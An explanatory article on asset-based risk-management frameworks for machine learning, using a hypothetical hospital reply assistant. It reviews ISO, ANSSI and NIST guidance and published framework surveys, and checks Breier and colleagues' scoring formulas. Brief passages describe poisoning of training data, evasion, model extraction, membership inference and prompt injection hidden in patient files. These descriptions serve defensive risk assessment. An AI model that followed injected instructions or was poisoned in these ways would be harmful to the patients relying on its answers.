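# Risk-management frameworks for machine learning systems and the asset-based approach

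## What a risk-management framework does, and what counts as an asset

A risk-management framework is a published procedure for finding out what could go wrong with a system, rating each risk, choosing safeguards and checking the result. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced some of the best-known frameworks for computer systems. Others came from governments, including Britain's CRAMM and France's EBIOS, according to *Security Risk Assessment in Internet of Things Systems* (2018). Technology companies, public agencies and academic researchers have since produced frameworks for machine learning. An organisation that takes the asset-based approach first lists what it wants to protect, then works out what threatens each item and which safeguards would help. In the attack-based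 approach, the organisation starts with a list of known attacks and checks which of them could work on its system.

### One system, and the terms for it

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant to answer patients' messages. A patient writes in through the website to ask whether her new tablets are safe to take with ibuprofen. Software searches the patient records for relevant entries and passes them, along with the message and some fixed instructions, to a large language model, which drafts a reply. A nurse reads the draft, corrects it and sends it. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, because the model works from documents that the software retrieves when the question arrives. The hospital took an existing model and trained it further on an archive of old replies by its own staff. It keeps the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on rented cloud servers.

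An asset is anything an organisation values and wants to protect. Here the assets include the patient records, the archive of old replies, the model, the drafts and the reply service as a whole.

A threat is a possible cause of harm to an asset. ISO/IEC 27005:2022, ISO's guidance on information security risk, sorts the sources of risk into human, environmental and technical, and notes that people can cause harm without intending it. A thief who wants the records is a threat, and so is a flood in the server room or a clerk who files a test result under the wrong name. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, uses the word more narrowly. In its *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), a threat is an intent to do harm, and accidents fall under a baseline of standard security rules. The difference matters for the hospital because an attacker or an ordinary model error can put the wrong dose in a draft. A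 team that uses the French definition has to make sure its baseline covers model errors.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat do harm, and a control is a safeguard that lowers a risk. ISO's definition of vulnerability covers weaknesses in controls as well as in assets. The nurse who checks each draft is a control, but is also a vulnerability if there are three hundred drafts to approve before lunch. Likelihood is the chance that something happens, expressed in words or numbers, and impact is the harm if it does. (The 2022 standard uses "consequence" where older documents use "impact".) Residual risk is the risk left once the controls are in place, and ISO notes that it can include risks nobody has identified.

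Harm to an asset usually involves the loss of one of three security properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the asset, and it is lost when a record leaks. Integrity means that nobody has wrongly changed the asset, and it is lost when someone doctors an allergy note. Availability means that the asset is there when needed, and it is lost when the records search crashes. ANSSI adds traceability, the ability to follow who did what. A hospital would want traceability because, if a reply injures a patient, somebody will need to know which records the model was given and who approved the draft.

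### The cycle

The work starts with scope, which ISO calls "context establishment". The hospital decides whether the assessment covers only the assistant or also the records system behind it. It names a risk owner, who has the authority to manage a given risk and is accountable for it. It also sets criteria for how much risk it will tolerate, preferably before anyone is committed to a particular project.

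Three steps follow, which ISO groups together as risk assessment. The team identifies risks and describes them. It analyses each one, to estimate how likely it is and how bad it would be. Then it evaluates the results against the criteria and decides which risks it can live with. ISO defines the level of a risk as a combination of consequences and their likelihood, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

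risk level = likelihood × impact

Suppose the hospital rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A draft that quotes another patient's record, rated 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, scores 12, and a two-hour outage, rated 4 and 2, scores 8. These scores can mislead, because a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) and a very rare disaster (1 × 5) both score 5, though few hospital boards would treat them alike. The ratings are also opinions. *Security Risk Assessment in Internet of Things Systems* found that most of the popular methods use ratings such as high, medium and low, and criticized them as subjective and imprecise.

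*Operationalising Information Security Management* (2026) describes one financial-technology firm's twelve-step process. Staff set the boundary, get senior management to approve it, value the assets and record how they depend on each other. After identifying threats and vulnerabilities, they rate impact from the asset's value and the estimated business loss, and likelihood from how often the threat occurs and how well existing controls work. The firm classes scores of 1 to 19 as negligible, with a twelve-month response time, and scores of 20 to 39 as minor, with a six-month response time. It calculates residual risk separately, and the cycle closes only when the risk owner has approved it.

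For each risk that is too high, an organisation can reduce it, avoid it, transfer it or accept it. Reducing covers most of what people think of as security, and ISO divides it into removing the source of the risk, making the event less likely and making the consequences milder. If the hospital limits the search to the records of the patient who wrote in, mix-ups between patients become much less likely. Avoiding means giving up the activity, so the hospital might keep the assistant away from questions about children's doses. Transferring usually means insurance or some other contract. ISO classes it as a form of sharing, which is a more accurate term because an insurer can pay the claim after a leak but cannot make the records private again. Accepting means making an informed decision to keep the risk and continuing to monitor it.

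A treatment can also create new risks, as ISO warns. For example, a hospital that logs every prompt and draft for later audits creates another copy of its patients' medical details.

Under the 2022 standard, an organization decides whether to accept the residual risk after treatment, according to *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a summary by PECB, a company that sells training in the standard. The previous edition made acceptance a separate stage. The decision can be uncomfortable, as an example in ANSSI's guide shows. A fictional vaccine manufacturer applies all the planned measures, but one risk remains high because an outside IT provider resists changing how it works. Management keeps the risk on record and considers buying a stake in the provider or replacing it.

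After monitoring, the team starts the process again. ISO describes a long strategic cycle, for changes in the organisation and its surroundings, and a shorter operational one, in which the team reviews and updates its scenarios. For information systems that need formal security approval, ANSSI gives the usual lengths as three years for the strategic cycle and one year for the operational cycle. A year is a long time for a hospital whose supplier may replace the underlying model sooner, though ANSSI also calls for an unscheduled update after a major event, such as the emergence of a new threat.

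### What belongs on the list

The companion standard ISO/IEC 27002 defined an asset as "anything that has value to the organisation". *What are "information assets"?*, a 2022 blog post, criticises this definition because it would include paperclips. The post also reports that experts and national delegations on the responsible ISO committee, which also prepared ISO/IEC 27005, argued for years about the term "information asset" before reaching a fragile truce.

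To make the definition usable, teams sort assets into two layers. ANSSI's *Guide EBIOS RM* (2024), which states that its method conforms to the 2022 standard, separates business assets from supporting assets. A business asset is information, a service or a process that the organisation needs for its mission. A supporting asset is a part of the information system that business assets depend on, such as a server, a room or a team of administrators. *Interoperable EU Risk Management Toolbox* (Papadatos, Rantos and colleagues, 2023), which draws on the 2018 edition, makes nearly the same distinction but calls the two layers primary and supporting assets. It describes supporting assets as the means by which someone can reach a primary one.

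In ANSSI's example of a vaccine manufacturer, one business asset is research and development, for which a pharmacist is responsible. It relies on the company's own servers, which hold all the research data, outside laboratories' servers, which hold part of it, and the machines that produce antigens. The IT department looks after the internal servers and the laboratories look after the rest, so the pharmacist runs none of them. A list of business assets alone would have left out the places where a thief might most easily get in.

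The list need not be long. ANSSI considers five to ten business assets enough for most studies, with one to three supporting assets each to begin with. For the hospital, a first version might look like this:

| What the hospital values | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Patient records | Records database, search software, staff accounts |
| Safe and prompt replies to patients | Trained model, fixed instructions, cloud servers, nurses who check drafts |
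| Archive of old replies | File storage, staff who select and clean the text |

Inventories made specially for AI, such as the one from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, run to far more entries.

The two layers also determine different parts of the risk rating. *Building a Cybersecurity Risk Metamodel for Improved Method and Tool Integration* (2024) assigns impact to business assets, because that is where the organisation suffers the loss, and feasibility to supporting assets, because they have the weaknesses an attacker can exploit. A stolen staff password, for example, matters mainly because of the records it gives access to.

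### Starting from assets or from events

Older guidance assumed that a team would identify risks by inspecting assets, threats and vulnerabilities in turn. *A Conceptual Framework* (Wan Mohamad, Abdul Molok and Abd Rahim, 2025) reports that the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 keeps this asset-based approach and adds an event-based one, in which a team evaluates events and their consequences. The team can often learn about these by asking top management and risk owners what worries them.

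At the hospital, an event-based assessment might begin with the chief executive's worst fear, that a patient follows bad advice from the assistant and dies. The team then works out who or what could cause that. An asset-based assessment might begin with the records database and ask what could corrupt it. Both can arrive at the same scenario, in which a false entry in a record leads to a dangerous draft. PECB associates the event-based approach with broad "strategic" scenarios and with judging severity, and the asset-based approach with detailed "operational" scenarios, likelihood and the choice of specific treatments. ANSSI's method accommodates both approaches. In one workshop, the team builds strategic scenarios around the business assets, and in the next it works out the technical steps on the supporting assets.

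Sources disagree about how much the choice between the two methods matters. According to O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, the British standard BS 7799-3 treats them as fundamentally identical, because an event is a threat exploiting a vulnerability. *AssessITS* (2024) makes a similar point about NIST's guidance, which allows a team to start from threats, assets or vulnerabilities, since the risk factors are the same and only the order changes. Wan Mohamad and colleagues also write that the approaches differ only in the level at which identification starts, but they argue that organisations rely too heavily on assets, because a list of things to protect encourages static defences while attackers adapt and automate. Their paper synthesises existing frameworks and does not test one method against the other, so it gives a reason to worry about stale asset lists but does not measure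 the harm they cause. *Security Risk Assessment in Internet of Things Systems* says that starting from assets keeps attention on what is critical rather than on passing threats, but that starting from threats better fits the current threat landscape.

Order probably does matter when time runs out, because a team gives its best hours to whatever it looks at first.

An event-based assessment also differs from an attack-based one, which needs a catalogue of attack techniques from the outset and tends to miss whatever the catalogue lacks. In an event-based assessment, the hospital's chief executive can name a dreaded event without knowing any attack techniques.

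### What machine learning changes

With ordinary software, a team can list the program and the data as separate assets and protect them separately. The separation is less clear for a trained model, because its weights are a product of the data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute a family of attacks to the "statistical, data-based nature" of such models, in addition to the threats that traditional software already faces.

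Suppose someone tampers with enough of the hospital's old replies that the model learns to recommend twice the safe dose of a common drug. The error passes from the archive into the model's weights, and then into drafts for patients whose own records are accurate. Restoring the archive from a backup does not repair the model. The hospital has to retrain it on clean text or try machine unlearning, a group of techniques for removing the influence of particular training examples, some of them only approximate. The model reads patient records afresh for each question, however, so a corrected record takes effect at the next query without retraining. The archive and the patient records therefore need separate lines on the asset list and separate recovery plans, even though they hold similar medical text.

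Confidential information, like errors, can pass from training data into a model. An attacker can sometimes get a generative model to reproduce parts of its training data with particular prompts. Even if the hospital deleted the archive, the weights might still reveal some of its contents, so a cautious hospital would guard the weights as strictly as the text they came from. The hospital also inherits any flaws in the model it started from, which it did not train and may be unable to inspect. Some frameworks formally map such dependencies between assets.

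Five attacks come up again and again in frameworks for machine learning:

- Poisoning corrupts the training data, or the training process itself, so that the trained model misbehaves.
- Evasion alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, as when a few marks on a stop sign make a vision system read it as a speed limit.
- Model extraction recovers the inner details of a model or builds a working copy of it, often from nothing more than its answers to queries.
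- Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training data, which for a model trained on one clinic's letters could reveal that a person was a patient there.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads, such as a referral letter in a patient's file, so that the model follows them.

Most of these fit the three security properties well enough. Vassilev and colleagues place evasion under integrity, and model extraction and membership inference under privacy, their nearest heading to confidentiality. Poisoning can damage integrity or availability, and in generative systems some forms also compromise privacy. Prompt injection appears under all three headings and under a fourth, misuse, which covers getting around the limits an owner has placed on a system. An employee who gets the hospital's assistant to write a scam letter leaks no records,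 alters no files and leaves the service running, so a team that checks only for confidentiality, integrity and availability could easily miss this case.

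## How reviews of these frameworks are built and what they found

*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the German organisation AlgorithmWatch had collected 167 sets of guidelines on responsible AI by March 2023. A hospital choosing a framework for its assistant is unlikely to read them all. If it relies on a review instead, it will see only the frameworks that the reviewers looked for and kept.

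A systematic review starts from written research questions. The reviewers turn these into search terms, run them in named databases and apply inclusion rules to the results. They record the same features for every document they keep and report any rare or missing features as gaps. A mapping study follows the same steps, but it aims to describe what exists, not to pool test results to find out what works.

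### Sixteen frameworks from November 2022

Xia and colleagues carried out a mapping study of existing frameworks, asking what characteristics they had and how each one assessed risk. In November 2022 they searched academic databases and used Google to find frameworks from outside academia. Their search terms combined AI or machine learning with risk or impact, and with an activity such as assessing, measuring, mitigating or managing. One author scored the candidates for concreteness (1, 0.5 or 0), two others reviewed the scores, and the team dropped high-level frameworks. It also dropped every academic paper, judging that these either discussed industrial frameworks it had already found or gave too little detail.

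Sixteen frameworks remained. Xia and colleagues call them industrial, although only one, Microsoft's, came from a company. Governments published or helped to produce nine, and non-governmental organisations published six. The table shows part of what the team recorded. "Vague" means that a framework mentions controls without specifying them.

| Framework and publisher | Intended for | Life-cycle stages | Controls |
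|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, draft (NIST, US) | Any sector | All | Vague |
| Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (European Commission expert group) | Any sector | All | Specified |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Any sector | Planning, design, testing | Specified |
| Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment (Dutch interior ministry) | Public sector | All | Vague |
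| AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit (UK Information Commissioner) | Any sector | All | None |
| Model AI Governance Framework (Singapore) | Any sector | Not stated | Specified |
| AI Assurance Framework (New South Wales) | Any sector | All | Vague |
| Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit (San Francisco and partners) | Any sector | Not stated | None |
| AI assessment tool (Pennsylvania) | Any sector | Planning, design | None |
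| Model rules on impact assessment (European Law Institute) | Public sector | Not stated | Specified |
| AI for Children toolkit (World Economic Forum) | Systems affecting children and young people | Not stated | Specified |
| Recommended practice on human well-being (IEEE, an engineers' association) | Any sector | All | Vague |
| Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template (Microsoft) | Any sector | Not stated | None |
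| Algorithmic impact assessments in healthcare (Ada Lovelace Institute, UK) | UK healthcare | All except implementation | Vague |
| AI Impact Assessment (ECP, Netherlands) | Any sector | Not stated | Vague |
| Impact assessment tool for public authorities (AlgorithmWatch) | Public sector | Not stated | Vague |

In all sixteen frameworks, the people who set and enforce AI policy, whether inside or outside the organisation, assess the developers' work. For six of the frameworks this seems to be the reviewers' inference, because only ten state whom they are for. Only three cover the people who buy AI systems. That is a serious omission for a hospital that acquired its model from somebody else, because its engineers cannot answer questions about training data they never saw. Only the Dutch ministry's framework specifies who should answer the questions at each stage.

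Xia and colleagues used Australia's eight AI ethics principles to compare the risks. All eleven frameworks that state their principles include human wellbeing and human-centred values. Nine include privacy and security, eight include accountability, and five include contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision an AI system made about them. Privacy and security count as one principle, so a framework that covers data protection law thoroughly but ignores poisoning could get the same mark as one that covers both.

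The team also divided risks into four factors. A hazard is a source of harm outside the system, exposure covers the people and things in its path, and vulnerability has much the same meaning as in security. The fourth, "mitigation risk", combines residual risk with any new risk that a control creates. All sixteen frameworks touch on vulnerability and fifteen on hazard and exposure, but only two, from New South Wales and ECP, touch on mitigation risk. The New South Wales entry is little more than the question "Are there any residual risks?" By this count, the other fourteen frameworks would not prompt a hospital to consider the risks that its own audit logs create.

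Thirteen of the frameworks are questionnaires or checklists in some form, and the other three give general guidance. The European and Canadian ones are online tools that calculate scores automatically. Xia and colleagues warn that the results still depend on assessors' subjective answers, and that many frameworks list their questions without considering how one answer affects another. Half describe the steps of an assessment to some extent, but none specifies what data, tools or money each step requires.

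Only five of the sixteen frameworks specify controls, while seven mention them vaguely and four leave them out. A hospital using one of the other eleven could finish with a list of risks and little idea of what to do about them. These categories involve some judgement. Xia and colleagues put the Information Commissioner's toolkit among the four without controls, but elsewhere they describe it and Pennsylvania's tool as spreadsheets in which users fill in system details or check whether they follow recommended practices for reducing risk.

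The sample is also four years old. Its NIST entry is a draft from August 2022, and the sample predates guidance such as the British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026. The toolkit is meant for people who procure, design and operate AI, and it covers projects that integrate commercial products.

### Reviews arranged by risk

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) covers regulation first, then risk identification and risk analysis. This order suits an organisation that first needs to know what the law requires. The EU's AI Act, for instance, obliges providers of high-risk systems to maintain a documented risk-management system throughout the life cycle. Canada's federal tool has 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and places each project on one of four levels. At the highest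 level, which covers decisions such as parole, a project needs outside peer review and yearly re-certification.

Yearly re-certification seems inconsistent with Xia and colleagues' entry for the Canadian tool, which lists no stage after testing. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, or the reviewers may have defined its scope differently. A hospital that needs to know what the tool covers after launch would have to check the tool itself.

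Irigoyen and colleagues describe their work as a systematic review but report no search terms or inclusion rules, so another team could not repeat it, and readers cannot tell whether a missing method was excluded or never found. The distinction between their last two headings is also unclear. They define the two steps much as ISO does but put a well-known classification of risks under analysis.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues' 2022 overview, *Towards Risk-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, separates risks at the data level from risks at the model level. McGee (2024) explains both in *Approaching Emergent Risks*, a study of risk management in British financial firms. Data-level risk arises because models learn from large amounts of existing data, so poor data can produce biased or inaccurate outputs, and merely holding the data creates privacy and security risks. Model-level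 risk comes from the mechanics of the system and includes bias and a lack of transparency. McGee argues that the overview concentrates on technical risks and neglects wider ethical ones.

The division gives the hospital a quick way to split work between the people who look after the archive and those who look after the model. It is less useful for tracing an attack, because a falsified dose in the archive starts as a data problem and becomes a model problem after training. The problem of a nurse having too many drafts to check also does not fit well at either level.

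*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these reviews, classifies 1,725 risks extracted from 74 documents and deliberately leaves out methods. The team's original search in April 2024, along with its follow-up of citations and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 unique records. Software that learns from reviewers' decisions ranked the records by likely relevance, and the team stopped after screening 7,945. It read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The other 31 came from experts' later recommendations.

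Slattery and colleagues classify the risks by cause and by type of harm. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other taxonomy divides the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average source document covered only eight of the subdomains, so a hospital that based its list of risks on a single document would probably miss many of them.

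The repository is much less helpful for deciding what to do first. It has no ratings of likelihood or severity and does not capture how risks interact. Slattery and colleagues also have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supplies some of the missing ratings through a Delphi study, in which experts give judgements over several rounds. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only subdomains they knew about, except on the measure of overall concern. The ratings are still opinions, though they come from a much larger group than any hospital could assemble.

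### Security and the missing academic methods

Xia and colleagues excluded academic papers, which removed most of the methods that score a machine learning system's assets, since these came largely from academic researchers. One example is *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real-world, Machine Learning Production Systems*, in which Bitton, Maman and colleagues list the assets of a typical system, describe who might attack it and with what abilities, and then identify threats and review known attacks. This is close to the asset-based approach in its plainest form, but the rule would exclude it however detailed it was. Xia and colleagues do cite an academic team's method for assessing machine learning security risks, which was still in progress at the time, but only in their discussion of related research.

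Their search terms probably narrowed the field further, because they did not include "security", "threat" or "attack". The search could easily have missed a threat-modelling guide that seldom used the word "risk". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists threat modelling and taxonomies as prominent methods of identifying risks.

Slattery and colleagues' rules leave out even more security work. They excluded documents about the process of assessing risk and documents about a single category of risk, so a catalogue of attacks on models would fail the second rule, and a method for rating those attacks would fail both. They added these two rules after registering their plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents. The repository still covers security, but attacks on AI systems occupy one of its 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains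 as a checklist in design reviews, where poisoning, evasion and prompt injection would all come under the same item.

Several reviews from 2025 and 2026 come closer to security risk assessment for machine learning, though none is a straightforward comparison of the methods. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) is a systematic review of attacks on language models. Its search terms included "attack", "threat" and variants of "security" and "vulnerability". It records whether each study contains a risk analysis, but its main subject is the attacks. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (2025), a thesis from the University of Tartu, draws 13 classes of attack from 45 academic and other sources. It then maps threats to business and system assets and matches them with security requirements and countermeasures. The review in this thesis is a first step towards a new asset-based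 method.

The broadest of the recent reviews is *AI Governance Risk Tiering for Sustainable Digital Infrastructure* (2026), by researchers at Qassim University in Saudi Arabia. They combined search terms for governance and cybersecurity, graded each study on five questions about its quality, and kept 95 studies. They found that most frameworks leaned towards either ethics and privacy or compliance and risk, and that few joined the two. They also point out that controls can conflict. For example, openness about how a model works may help the public hold its owner to account, but it can also help an attacker. The paper is inconsistent about the number of records in its search, giving 450 in the abstract and 2,918 in the methods section.

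*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares security methods directly on eight dimensions. It fairly criticizes earlier academic methods that score confidentiality, integrity and availability, because their results depend on weights that experts assign and they have no fixed rule for getting from something an assessor can inspect to a severity rating. But the comparison includes the paper's own method. People who propose a method tend to compare it with others on the points it was designed to improve, so a hospital should treat such a table as an argument for the new method.

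The general reviews and the security methods also differ on whose losses count. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter observe that software risk assessment has mostly concerned harm to the organisation that develops a system. They found that only one of the twelve risks in an older software taxonomy, safety, covered effects on users, society or the environment. Many of the sixteen frameworks that Xia and colleagues reviewed start from the people an AI system affects. A hospital that adopts an asset-based security method would therefore need to list patients' safety explicitly as an asset, because a list of servers, records and models could leave it out.

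### Whether anyone has tested the frameworks

None of these reviews tested whether using a framework makes a system safer. Xia and colleagues write in their conclusion that they aimed to evaluate effectiveness, but they evaluated the content of documents. They credit a framework for including a question about residual risk, whether or not anyone answers it properly. Irigoyen and colleagues say that current approaches often lack thorough empirical validation across different kinds of organisation, and their overview adds none. The Qassim researchers criticise earlier reviews for describing perceived risks without evaluating whether controls work, but their study also analyses published literature.

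Reviews of controls have the same weakness. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classifies controls but acknowledges that it does not evaluate their effectiveness, their cost or how they affect one another. A hospital would want this information before deciding which control to pay for first.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the adequacy of the documents in which developers of the most advanced models set out how they will manage severe risks. It distinguishes this kind of review from those that describe the documents without scoring them. Scoring can reveal a vague threshold or a missing commitment, but it cannot show whether the company's staff follow the document or whether following it would prevent an accident.

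*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) is the review closest to this question. It examines how researchers evaluate tools meant to make AI development more responsible, and found that they focused on whether people could use a tool and neglected whether it changed how developers worked or what they produced. At the hospital, for example, a team could easily fill in a well-designed questionnaire and then launch the assistant exactly as it had already planned.

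The study recommends borrowing methods from education and medicine, where researchers routinely evaluate interventions. A trial of a risk-management framework might give several teams the same system to assess, randomly assign half of them to use the framework, and compare the risks each group found and the controls it chose. This would show how the framework affected the teams' assessments. To find out whether it reduced harm to patients, researchers would also need incident records from hospitals that used the framework and from similar hospitals that did not.

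## Breier and colleagues' framework: scoring controls by the assets they protect

In December 2020, four researchers, two of them at HP Labs in Bristol, published *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, which follows the asset-based approach very closely (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020). Their method scores an organisation's controls by how much they protect its assets. The assessor lists the assets, assigns each a value, and records which controls protect it and how well staff have carried them out. Xia and colleagues left academic methods of this kind out of their mapping study. The paper includes its formulas and a worked example, so readers can check the calculations.

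Breier and colleagues accept that new attacks are hard to predict, but argue that an organisation can still examine its own defences. They also explain that older frameworks do not suit machine learning because a model depends on its training data and takes inputs too large and varied to test in full. Every model also makes some errors, so an attacker could raise the error rate slightly and the owner might attribute the losses to ordinary error.

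### The 31 factors

The paper calls controls "evaluation factors" and lists 31 of them in four groups.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Data (7) | Quality of collected training data, labelling quality, data flow, data storage, data governance, data quality reviews, use of public and other outside data |
| Model (7) | Governance, storage, robustness, change control, redundant computation, deployment guarantees, runtime validation |
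| Execution environment (7) | System patches and versioning, software integrity, supply chain security, backups, maintenance, network monitoring, deployment validation |
| General security (10) | Roles and responsibilities, accountability, staff awareness and training, identity and access control, business continuity and disaster recovery, incident reporting, incident response, forensics, review of incident strategy, communication of recovery activities |

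An IT department with no machine learning experience would recognise most of the last two groups. Six of the ten general factors concern what happens during or after an incident, a subject that technical papers on attacks usually cover less.

Every factor has a scale with three levels. These are three of them, slightly shortened:

| Factor | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling quality | An outside party labelled the data and nobody checked it | A trustworthy outside party labelled it, but nobody checked it | Someone checked all the labels |
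| Model robustness | Developers ignore adversarial attacks | Developers train security-critical models to resist a set list of attacks | Developers train all models to resist potential attacks |
| Deployment guarantees | A third party runs the model | The client runs it | The organisation runs it in-house |

The assessor turns the level into an implementation score from 0 to 1. The levels most naturally correspond to 0, 0.5 and 1, but the assessor may choose any value in between.

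Some of the scales would fit the hospital badly. It keeps its model on rented cloud servers, so it would probably get the lowest mark for deployment, which the paper describes as "no knowledge of the deployment environment, no security guarantees", even though a large cloud company may well protect its servers better than a hospital protects servers in its basement. The highest level for robustness is also a problem, because no developer can show that a model resists every potential attack.

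The list also has gaps. Breier and colleagues describe model extraction, but none of the 31 factors is a limit on queries. No factor covers prompt injection either, which is unsurprising for a list from 2020 but matters a good deal for the hospital's assistant. The closest factors are access control and runtime validation. The hospital would have to write the missing factors itself, along with their scales and weights.

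### From ratings to scores

The evaluation has ten steps:

1. Experts give each factor six base weights from 0 to 5. These rate how much it contributes to confidentiality, integrity and availability, first "proactively" (preparing for trouble, as automatic backups do) and then "reactively" (dealing with an incident, as a forensic investigation does).
2. The assessor removes factors that do not apply and records the reasons. Labelling quality, for instance, means nothing for a model that learns from unlabelled data.
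3. The assessor lists the assets and tasks that depend on the models and rates the importance of each from 1 to 100.
4. For every pair of factor and asset, the assessor rates from 0 to 5 how much the factor contributes to protecting the asset.
5. A formula combines the base weights with these contributions to give relative weights.
6. The assessor varies the implementation scores to see which factors move the result most.
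7. The assessor rates how well the organisation has implemented each factor.
8. The assessor multiplies each implementation score by its relative weight.
9. Adding up the products gives a score for each of the six combinations of security property and timing.
10. The assessor judges whether the protection is sufficient, or more expensive than it needs to be, and looks for the cheapest improvements.

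It makes sense to run the sensitivity test before assigning ratings, because the assessor can then give rough ratings to factors that barely affect the result and spend more time on the ones that matter.

The base weights in the first step are meant to stay the same from one evaluation to the next, but the paper gives them only for the three controls in its example, not for its 31 factors. An organisation that adopts the method has to supply 186 base weights itself and, with four assets, make as many as 124 judgements about contributions. Two hospitals that each chose their own base weights could not usefully compare their scores.

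For a given asset, property and timing, let B be a control's base weight, M its contribution to the asset and S its implementation score.

relative weight = (B × M) ÷ (the sum of B × M over all controls)

protection score = the sum, over all controls, of relative weight × S

If no control contributes anything, the relative weights are all zero. Otherwise they add up to 1, so the protection score is a weighted average of the implementation scores.

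The paper combines the assets in two ways. Its "final score" is the plain average of their protection scores. Its "total coverage" takes account of what they are worth:

total coverage = the sum, over all assets, of protection score × (asset value ÷ total value of all assets)

### Three controls and four assets

Breier and colleagues illustrate the method with three controls and four unnamed assets, worth 45, 10, 35 and 75 points. They suggest the controls could be load balancing, which spreads requests over several servers; data storage with redundancy and strong authentication; and training that makes a model more robust. The table gives their inputs, with C, I and A standing for the three security properties.

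| Control | Proactive weights (C, I, A) | Reactive weights (C, I, A) | Contribution to assets 1, 2, 3, 4 | Cost if fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 2, 4 | 15,000 |
| Data storage | 2, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 30,000 |
| Robust training | 4, 4, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 5, 0, 1, 0 | 12,000 |

For example, in proactive availability for asset 1, load balancing contributes 4 × 1 = 4, storage contributes 1 × 2 = 2, and robust training contributes nothing. The relative weights of load balancing and storage are therefore 4/6 and 2/6, or about 0.67 and 0.33.

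Now suppose the assessor finds load balancing barely started (0.2), storage in very good order (0.9) and robust training less than half done (0.4). Asset 1 scores 0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.9, which comes to 0.43. The same sum for the other assets gives:

| Asset | Value | Weight of load balancing | Weight of storage | Proactive availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
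| 3 | 35 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 75 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The plain average is about 0.46, but total coverage is about 0.34, because asset 4 has the worst score and 45% of the total value, while asset 2 has by far the best score and only 6% of the value. With the same controls, an organisation would look considerably safer if it reported the average instead of coverage. Coverage is the better figure for deciding what to pay for because it gives the most weight to the most valuable asset.

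With the same implementation scores, proactive coverage is 0.72 for confidentiality and 0.73 for integrity, and reactive coverage is 0.79 and 0.77 respectively. Reactive coverage for availability is only 0.19, because the organisation has neglected load balancing, the one control here that helps to restore a service after an incident.

One entry in the paper's table of relative weights does not follow from its inputs. The table gives storage a weight of 1.00 for reactive availability of asset 2, but every weight there should be zero, because storage has a base weight of 0 for reactive availability and load balancing contributes nothing to asset 2. With storage at 0.9, the misprint would give asset 2 a score of 0.9 for a kind of protection it does not have, and raise the plain average for reactive availability from 0.15 to about 0.38. According to the abstract, the method will show which measures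 "might be missing completely", but the misprint hides such a case.

The other, smaller error is in the weights for reactive confidentiality of asset 3. The inputs are 4 × 1 for storage and 2 × 1 for robust training, so the weights should be 0.67 and 0.33, but the paper gives 0.57 and 0.43. It also gives two of the normalised asset values as 0.28 and 0.46, although 45/165 and 75/165 round to 0.27 and 0.45. None of these errors undermines the formulas, but a team that tests its spreadsheet against the example will get different results.

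### Why add the scores up?

The method is a variation on simple additive weighting, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (2026) describes the technique as still one of the most widely adopted of its kind, because it is intuitive and easy to compute. People normally use it to rank options such as job candidates or factory sites, but Breier and colleagues use it to rank controls by how much each adds to coverage.

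They considered more elaborate methods, including the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare items two at a time, but left out paired comparisons because the assessor would have too much to enter. The 31 factors form 465 pairs, and an assessor would have to go through them separately for each of the six combinations of property and timing. However, an option can come first under additive weighting and second under paired comparison, especially when the scores are close, according to *A Critical Perspective on Safeguard Selection Processes* from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems.

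Adding scores also lets a high score in one place make up for a low score in another. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, list this among the method's limitations and describe an alternative that raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In their example of four options, both methods put the same two at the top but ranked the other two in opposite orders. The difference can be much larger in Breier and colleagues' example, where asset 1 would score 0.30 for proactive availability by adding but 0 by multiplying if load balancing were missing altogether. Zero is too harsh if the storage still works, but 0.30 might lead a manager to think that work on load balancing had begun. Breier and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores for particular factors, assets or groups, which would partly solve the problem, but they do not suggest what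 the minimums should be.

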